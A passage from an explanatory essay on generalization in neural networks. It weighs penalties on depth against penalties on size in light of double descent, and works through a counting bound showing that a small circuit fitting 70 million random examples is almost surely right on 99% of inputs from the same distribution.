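One reply is to penalize depth instead of size. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so engineers could make networks much shallower without losing performance. A commenter added that double descent experiments usually vary the width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed if their operations happen in parallel. Measured by parallel running time, the smallest network that fits the data isn't especially fast, and the experiments are not evidence against favouring speed. But neither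 reply penalizes total size, which Christiano's question is about.

For exactly minimal circuits, a counting argument gives a better answer. There are about $2^{960{,}000}$ circuits with up to 30,000 gates and 20 inputs, and a similar figure holds for somewhat longer inputs. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has a chance of at most $0.99^m$ of getting $m$ random examples right. The chance that any such circuit gets them all right is therefore at most

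$$2^{960{,}000}\times 0.99^m.$$

With 70 million correctly labelled examples, this probability is less than one in $10^{16{,}000}$. If a circuit of that size fits all the examples, it is almost certainly right on at least 99% of new inputs drawn in the same way. The bound doesn't guarantee that networks at the worst point of double descent generalize, because they are often about as large as their data set, and the data often contain wrong labels. A minimal circuit for a regular task could be far smaller than its data set, even if gradient descent can't find it.

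The bound allows errors on up to 1% of inputs. It doesn't apply when the inputs come from a different source, as they do once the electricity forecaster has finished testing.
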